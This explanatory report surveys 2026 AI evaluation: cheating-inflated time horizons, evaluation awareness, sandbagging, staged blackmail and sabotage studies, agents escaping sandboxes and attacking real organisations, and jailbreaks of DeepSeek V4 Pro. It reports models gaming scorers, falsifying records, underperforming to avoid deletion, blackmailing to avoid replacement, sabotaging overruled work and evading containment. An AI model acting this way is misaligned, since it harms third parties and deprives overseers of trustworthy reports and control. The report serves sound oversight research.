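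METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust, but the 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful for two purposes. It is the best guide to whether GPT-5.6 Sol can be left alone with a long job, because a customer who wants working software gains nothing from a program that passes the checks without working. It is also the best for comparisons with older models, because METR normally scores cheating the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this estimate places the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. However, the estimate's interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be well ahead of Opus 4.6.

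An official worried about dangerous capabilities should suspect that 11.3 hours is too low, because METR's rule counts cheating as failure even though the model might have been able to do the task honestly. But 270 hours isn't a sensible planning figure either, because many of the shortcuts exist only in tests. An attacker has no reason to respect a test's rules, but a real company's network doesn't contain a hidden file with the expected answer. The most defensible summary for this official is that the model can probably do tasks of around 11 hours and that METR could not find its upper limit with these tasks.

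None of the horizons measures whether the model follows its instructions. To find that out, the official should ask how often the model cheated and in what circumstances.

Because its own measurement had failed, METR judged the risk from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, and would not make fully automated AI research possible. Although METR had unusually good access, it still relied partly on OpenAI's claims to reach this conclusion.

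### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. The clues that reveal a test are hard to remove. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that it had put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

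UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one set of pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so it measures propensity. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

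A year or two earlier, models rarely said they thought they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) puts the rate at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models. But counting these remarks can miss most of the cases in which a model recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said it thought it was being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

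The 96% is easy to over-read, because a model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed what it does. The figure would also matter less if Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious during ordinary work, because it would then have no special behaviour for tests. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models could distinguish tests from real use when prompted to.

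Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of a test affects Mythos 5.2's choices by examining the model's internal activity during Anthropic's own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts the evidence connected this awareness to something specific the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic does accept that the awareness makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

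In one small experiment, telling a model that it was being tested greatly reduced how often it cheated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task.

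Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, so evaluators can't assume that test results are the optimistic case. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how a test worked heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. A model that assumes the point is to finish the job, for instance, might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. Models that did better in OpenAI's test still tended to do better in real use, so the test could rank them even though it got the rates wrong.

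Test awareness is less of a problem for capability tests than for propensity tests. Suspecting a test does not give a model the ability to take over a network, so a success without cheating shows that ability whether or not the model suspected a test. Awareness can distort the result mainly by giving the model a reason to do badly. A propensity test measures what the model chooses to do, and awareness may change that choice.

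Propensity tests can still provide some evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. After Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during a UK AISI hacking test in July 2026, researchers could not at first establish how far it had believed the situation was fictional (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would hurt real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it believes nothing is real.

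Good behaviour is harder to interpret than cheating. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates from the security company Gray Swan that ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. The low scores may well reflect better training, but they may also reflect models recognising the test. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 cheats less when it knows that someone is measuring. METR raised this concern in June, when it said that a much cleaner record from a later model could be a worse sign than the obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it.

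### When a model might hide an ability

A model might sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when it can tell which ability a test measures and a high score would lead to an outcome it is inclined to avoid. Tests of dangerous capabilities fit this description because a high score can delay the model's release or lead to closer supervision. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says a model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

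IAPS describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Nobody had told o3 to preserve itself, but the scenario gave it a reason to fail. The case is weaker evidence that models hide abilities in ordinary tests, where a high score carries no apparent threat of deletion.

Sandbagging across a large set of tasks would also be difficult to do well, because the model would have to fail consistently and by a believable amount while keeping its intention out of any reasoning that testers read. Evaluators can't assume this will stay difficult. UK AISI has tried ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another looks for it. Redwood Research suggests measuring the skills a model would need to evade an assessment, such as noticing a test and controlling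 what its reasoning reveals. A clean assessment should count for less the better the model is at these skills.

### How evaluators check their results

Reading transcripts is the basic check, but for closed models it depends on the developer supplying the raw reasoning. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of its cheating study because it did not have full access to their reasoning. The number of transcripts is another difficulty. After the July incident, the institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the autumn, the institute released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

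An independent monitor can cover more runs than people can read. A monitor that checks only actions needs almost nothing from the developer, because the commands run on the tester's own machines. Letting it read the model's reasoning as well helps, but perhaps less each year. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技 mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

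**Isolation.** Cutting a test off from the internet stops a model from looking up answers and protects outsiders, but it also makes the test less realistic. A tester can run an open-weight model on a sealed network, but a closed model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the tester has to keep at least that connection open. UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in July and is now adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

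The easiest remedy is to report results under more than one scoring rule. METR could do this because it had the transcripts and knew which attempts were suspect. It needed nothing from OpenAI except permission to publish.

None of these checks does much about evaluation awareness, and the remedies for that depend more on the developer. One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI takes past conversations with identifying details removed and has a new model continue them, and Anthropic bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts. Outside evaluators would need those records to do the same. Even then, a simulated tool may return something inconsistent and reveal the test. Developers can also monitor their models in actual use, which avoids the artificial setting, but rare failures may take a long time to appear and monitors may miss them.

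Another remedy is to alter the model's internal activity to reduce its awareness of being tested, then check whether its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reports that reducing awareness in this way increased covert misbehaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which Apollo Research (2026) argues outside evaluators must have. Apollo warns that without this access, governments may soon find it hard to verify claims that a model will stay under human control.

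### Agreeing on methods

Government testers have begun to standardise some of this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after CAISI hosted them in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government described the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator.

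Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a first set of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. In July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, they published fuller guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It starts with how to define an evaluation's purpose and select suitable tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says the guidance is for outside evaluators and for organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

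The guidance covers tests that score each answer without direct human judgement, often by using another model. Automated scoring makes results easier to repeat and compare across countries, but much still has to be checked in other ways. UK AISI, for example, still needs people to read transcripts before it will vouch for a hacking score.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the network's related series, recommends that evaluators publish enough for readers to understand a result and use it responsibly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean always explaining how METR scored the cheating when quoting the model's time horizon.

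## Claims of misalignment: staged blackmail and escapes from test environments

A model is misaligned when it acts against the aims of the people who built it or are using it. Misalignment is harder to test than hacking skill because it concerns what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. Until 2026, most of the public evidence came from scenarios that researchers had staged. Between April and August 2026, models from several companies escaped test environments or broke into real systems, which gave governments actual incidents to react to.

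### Blackmail in a fictional office

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, covering 16 models from several developers. The best-known scenario had first appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model access to a fictional company's email, where it learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the set-up left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail.

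Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Fortune reports 79% as the lowest rate, but VentureBeat gives a range of 65% to 96% for the leading models. According to Fortune, the researchers acknowledged that real deployments usually offer a model "much more nuanced alternatives".

Opus 4 also blackmailed far more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real than in runs where it wrote that it was a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger. But the experiment didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. An experiment like peralice's, which adds a line about testing to the prompt, is a better way to check whether the belief affects the behavior.

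### The critique from UK AISI researchers

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those attempts produced striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

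Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. GPT-4 famously tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.

Other studies lack a control condition. Suppose a model is told both to finish some maths problems and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. It may be resisting shutdown, or it may just be handling contradictory instructions badly. Summerfield and colleagues propose comparing such cases with an equally contradictory but harmless one, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result is much less alarming.

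They point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the researchers closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone at a real company. They also object to words such as "willing" and "pretending", because models can play many roles, and playing one convincingly doesn't show how a model behaves outside that role.

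Summerfield and colleagues are right about the rate. The comparison with an actor is weaker, because an actor's threat is pretend, while a model playing a blackmailer with a working email account sends a real one. Whether the threat came from a goal or a role matters little to an employer deciding what permissions to give an AI agent, but it matters for forecasting how often such threats will happen, since a role depends on cues that may never appear in a real office. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments, and they do not call scheming impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

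### Better experiments, and one real case

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, one of whom works at UK AISI, meet some of these objections in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026). In their main scenario, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, and its managers have overruled it. The team ran each of 12 models through this scenario 20 times, counted the outcomes and published all 240 transcripts.

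Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Several of those ten interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6, which did so in 13 runs. The 95% interval for Gemini's rate of hidden interference is 34% to 74%, and a model that hid no interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%.

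Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different scenario might have changed which models misbehaved. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It hid sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference.

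Another scenario shows how hard it can be to say what an aligned model would do. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his company. In one run it helped him hide the payment from investors. In another it found signs of the fraud and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop taking action. People who object to what the model did in the first run may disagree about whether it was right to warn the investors in the second.

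Lynch and colleagues also describe an unstaged attempt to coerce a real person, though it was very different from the fictional office scenario. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### What a perfect score is worth

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the 2025 tests, never resorting to blackmail. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came largely from pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The later safety training consisted mostly of chat and did too little to prevent misbehaviour by a model working with tools. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company blaming "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving." On this account, the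 model is playing a part it has read many times, much like the actor in *Lessons from a Chimp*.

Anthropic tried several ways to reduce Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in three staged tests. Training the model on examples of resisting temptations similar to those in the tests lowered the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well and needed only a small fraction of the data.

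A good score on a published misalignment test may show mainly that the developer trained for it, a familiar problem with public capability benchmarks. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

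Anyone with a paid account could run the office scenario on the public models in the study, change the wording and add the missing controls, which is enough to find out how much the result depends on the script. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's explanation of the cause, because it rests on training data and experimental versions of its models. They also could not see how models behaved inside the companies, where the most serious incidents of 2026 began.

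### Five incidents in the summer of 2026

Hindustan Times' *Not Skynet — yet* counts four companies whose models escaped a test environment or acted online in ways their developers had not approved. UK AISI also had an incident.

| Models | Who disclosed it | What they did | How they got out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Broke into systems at Hugging Face, an AI platform, and at OpenAI | Got past controls meant to keep them offline |
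| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Anthropic, 30 July | Broke into three organisations' systems | A testing partner had left internet access open by mistake |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta, 5 August | Altered another firm's internal environment | An error by the same partner |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Frontier Security, a US company, 7 August | Left a sandbox but attacked nobody | Got past the sandbox's controls |
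| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in a UK AISI test | UK AISI, within two weeks of noticing on 28 July | Took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations | UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access |

Only two of the five cases in the table involved a model breaking through the barrier around it, and in one of those the model attacked nobody. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* therefore exaggerated when it said in August that every frontier model seemed to have broken free and launched a devastating attack on other companies.

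The most serious case is OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company was measuring hacking ability with reduced safeguards when agents it had meant to isolate got online and began to cooperate. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5%.

The break-in leaves little doubt about what the agents can do. The best evidence on what they tend to do comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents joined even though their written reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their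 task, while others refused.

OpenAI says one of the agents' main aims was to look up solutions online. The outside team concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject any answer they got by cheating. Both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, and they differ more in emphasis than in fact, because OpenAI also describes this mistake.

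Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, but they deliberately falsified records in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the team saw were small trials and were easy to notice, but evaluators who rely on transcripts can't assume the same of later attempts.

The test encouraged this persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI was also slow to react. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp the significance.

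OpenAI had not applied its reasoning monitors to these tests. It says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, and that the software and instructions used for ChatGPT can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

Those are vendor claims, and OpenAI had not asked the outside team to check its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the earlier misbehaviour during training and the following week, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the team says that any important redactions are noted in the report. The team could not run the unreleased model, so it could not test whether the agents would have behaved better with solvable tasks or clearer limits.

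After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model broke into real systems. Most of the other runs probably never brought Claude into contact with a real target, so the rate of one run in 23,500 is less useful for judging tendency than what the models did once they saw signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in four runs and continued in all four. Mythos 5 suspected it but then decided it was in a simulation after all, while an unreleased model stopped.

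Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, which was untrue. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is fair for the start of each run but hard to accept for what Opus 4.7 did later.

Anthropic also cautiously suggested that more advanced models may respond better. Since then the evidence has been mixed. In September UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on real websites. In most of those cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which a misconfigured network does not easily explain.

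UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which makes it harder to compare the models. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code.

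The agents did not escape, because the institute had left their internet access open. It also had not told them to leave real people alone, and it had misconfigured some runs so that the task seemed impossible by legitimate means. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. This suggests that the behavior reflected the agents' tendencies as well as loose controls, and later simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues support that reading.

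Less is public about Meta's incident. Hindustan Times reports that Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a weakness in another company's service after the testing firm Irregular had left internet access open. This shows that the model has some ability to exploit such weaknesses and that the test was poorly contained. To judge whether the model tends to attack real companies, one would need the transcript to see whether it had any sign that this company was real.

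Kimi K3's escape is the easiest for outsiders to check, because Moonshot has published the model's weights and UK AISI gives away the sandbox software. The model broke out of that software, not the British government's own systems, though the Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* could leave readers thinking otherwise.

Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, argued that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails "makes this a very good hacking model". But missing guardrails don't make a model skilled, and the joint assessment two weeks earlier had found Kimi K3 far behind the American models at hacking.

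### Advertisement or warning?

*Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), an analysis by China's state news agency Xinhua, raised the possibility of commercial hype. It quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who said the warning about an unreleased model's hacking skill "conveniently serves as an ad for it". David Sacks had made a similar charge against Anthropic over Mythos Preview in April.

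A company that sells AI for security work can profit from a reputation for hacking. But OpenAI did not choose the timing of its disclosure, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in. OpenAI then paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the break-ins it reported, since the two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed them. UK AISI has nothing to sell, but it was set up to find such behaviour and looks more useful when it does.

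Xinhua also quotes Andrew Soltan of Oxford University, who said that this happened only because people had deliberately turned the guardrails off, and that AI had not gone rogue by itself. OpenAI's hundredfold figure supports his first claim. However, Anthropic's models still had their safety training, and the missing guardrails don't explain why agents wrote that an attack was wrong and then joined it.

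At the other extreme, one of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The transcripts support calling it a warning, but a week of transcripts can't settle whether there will be another, because that depends on future models.

### What policymakers made of it

The blackmail study gives legislators a fair argument for testing AI agents before anyone lets them control email or money, but it doesn't estimate how often agents will misbehave. It would also make a poor legal standard, because the scenario is public and developers can train for it. Sonnet 4.5 would have scored almost perfectly on it despite its behaviour elsewhere.

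The European Commission's response fits the evidence well. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models. Those questions make sense whether the cause was a bad tendency in the model or an open network connection. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of research, but their argument concerns the Commission's powers rather than what happened.

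In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. OpenAI's incident supports the first claim. Anthropic's and Meta's incidents support it less, because their models used access that people had left open. The second claim needs evidence about how fast AI can improve itself, which agents cheating on a test do not provide.

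In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the incident proves that no company working in secret will solve AI safety, and calls for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." Hugging Face could not have known about the model that attacked it, which is a good argument for telling outsiders more about unreleased models. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone access to them, because attackers would benefit as well as defenders.

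The biggest dispute was over Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit.

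The charge is plausible because rules like these cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic would help write them. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which could reflect real concern or established companies protecting their position. But the waiting period would bind Anthropic whenever it had the strongest model. A self-interested proposal can still be good, so each part has to be judged on the evidence for it.

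The case for evaluators inside companies is strong. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so a rule requiring approval only before release would not have stopped it. Someone with access to OpenAI's training records in May might have recognised the early signs. The case for the waiting period depends on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, such as METR's findings at Anthropic. The incidents are much less relevant to it, since the agents at OpenAI were taking a hacking test and not designing their successors. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, he said no incident had prompted the decision.

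## What independent researchers can test without government status

Dario Amodei's plan would put outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, but most researchers who study AI models have neither an invitation from the developer nor government backing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which surveyed the field up to December 2025, found that most evaluators outside the companies had the same access as an ordinary user. They can still learn a good deal from that access, particularly about whether safeguards work.

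### FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

FAR.AI published its test of V4 Pro's safeguards on 11 May 2026, ten days after CAISI's report on the model's capabilities. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) say they ran the test through DeepSeek's official API, which required no access that other customers couldn't get.

The researchers first sent V4 Pro undisguised harmful requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it refused every one. Then they tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. They estimated that the quickest would take an attacker about 15 minutes and the slowest two and a half hours, and that none required expertise in machine learning.

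The undisguised requests served as a control, showing that V4 Pro had safeguards but that these failed when requests were disguised. An agency that had tried only the undisguised requests would have given V4 Pro a perfect score.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse, so Struppek and colleagues checked for that. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

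The quickest jailbreak FAR.AI used on DeepSeek V4 Pro came from social media, where someone had shared it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on V4 Pro without changes. DeepSeek had either left a publicly known vulnerability unfixed or tried to fix it and failed.

When a company hosts a model itself, it can respond to a report like this by adding a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. DeepSeek can do the same for its own service, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working as long as anyone runs them.

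A government that learns of a flaw in a closed model's safeguards can ask the developer to fix it. If the model's weights are already public, officials can only plan for the possibility that anyone may use it without safeguards. The test would have been most useful before the release, when DeepSeek could still have changed the weights, but outsiders had no access then.

The success rates measure how often the model complied, not how much harm its answers could do. Struppek and colleagues call the answers detailed and capable, but they didn't compare them with what the same person could find online or get from another model. The argument over Fable 5 depended on that comparison. A skilled user can remove an open model's safeguards anyway, so FAR.AI's result matters mostly because unskilled users can bypass them in 15 minutes with a copied prompt.

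### DualChem and questions with two uses

FAR.AI's requests were plainly harmful, but many worrying questions are not, because the same chemical process may produce a useful material or a dangerous one. DualChem, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with CAISI and published in October 2026, focuses on these dual-use questions.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a benchmark of 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each score is about four percentage points, so luck doesn't explain the gap between the typical model and the best.

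The public safety implications of 67% accuracy are harder to judge because FedScoop gives no scores for human chemists or for novices working without AI. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much help a novice could get. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of that. Measuring it directly requires human volunteers, like those in UK AISI's experiment on laboratory protocols.

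DualChem's more useful finding is that models did not refuse more often when a question's risk was high and its benefit low, though Sehwag had expected them to. Models often flagged a question as dual-use and answered it anyway, which isn't a fault in itself, because most people who ask such questions probably have good reasons. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed a lot from the experts'.

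DualChem is a held-out benchmark, so outsiders can't repeat the test. They can write their own, however, and two other groups found similar problems that year:

- *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a chemistry start-up, includes a test of refusals. Many models either refused a wide range of harmless chemistry or helped with controlled substances. The results also depended on how the question represented the molecule, which has nothing to do with how dangerous it is.
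- *CyberDualEval* (2026) covers hacking. It has 430 tasks, each in three phases: analysing a software flaw, writing code that demonstrates it, and writing an exploit. It scores an answer by how much of the remaining work it saves an attacker. The models did not distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests.

The three tests share neither questions nor scoring rules, so a quirk in DualChem's design is unlikely to explain its result on refusals.

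### Evaluators who also sell to developers

Scale AI is an awkward choice as a neutral examiner. It names OpenAI and the Pentagon's AI office among the users of its evaluation service, and it has sold training data to leading developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, though OpenAI said it had begun doing so before the deal. Google was reportedly planning to leave too.

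Scale therefore has a reason to favour Meta, its part-owner, when it compares models, and a reason not to offend its other customers. Scale also sells training data, and a company that writes a private test knows what data would raise a model's score on it. Keeping the questions secret from developers helps only if Scale also keeps them from its own sales and data teams.

There is no sign that Scale has misused DualChem. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and CAISI worked on the benchmark. CAISI could remove much of the remaining doubt by running the test itself and publishing each model's score.

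Scale's commercial interest is easier to see in its policy advice. In *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), published on 20 May, Scale AI argued that outside evaluators should be the "backbone" of government testing and that the United States could not evaluate a new Chinese model within days. CAISI had published its results on DeepSeek's V4 Pro less than three weeks earlier, eight days after the model's release.

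When Scale AI announced the first version of the partnership in February 2025, it said developers could have their models tested and then choose whether to share the results with the government, so a developer could withhold bad results.

Nonprofits have conflicts too, although theirs are milder. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR's admission that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." METR also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. Experts without such ties are difficult to find in a field of a few dozen organisations.

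The consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay for Accenture staff to work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic said that funding for the evaluators should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

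In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading developers to pay into a common fund for assessments. An evaluator could then criticise one company without losing its income. But the industry would still be paying, so evaluators might go easy on practices that every company shares.

Donations avoid that problem and can grow quickly. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But donations don't give evaluators access to a developer's offices, so a financially independent evaluator can still fear losing access after a harsh report.

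*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several rules from accounting, including waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Other industries consider an auditor's independence threatened once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its income. According to the paper, AI auditors probably could not stay below that limit because there are so few leading developers to audit.

### What an auditor could conclude with deeper access

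*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels. Each higher level requires more access and lets an auditor rule out more ways of being wrong about a company. The cost estimates are rough.

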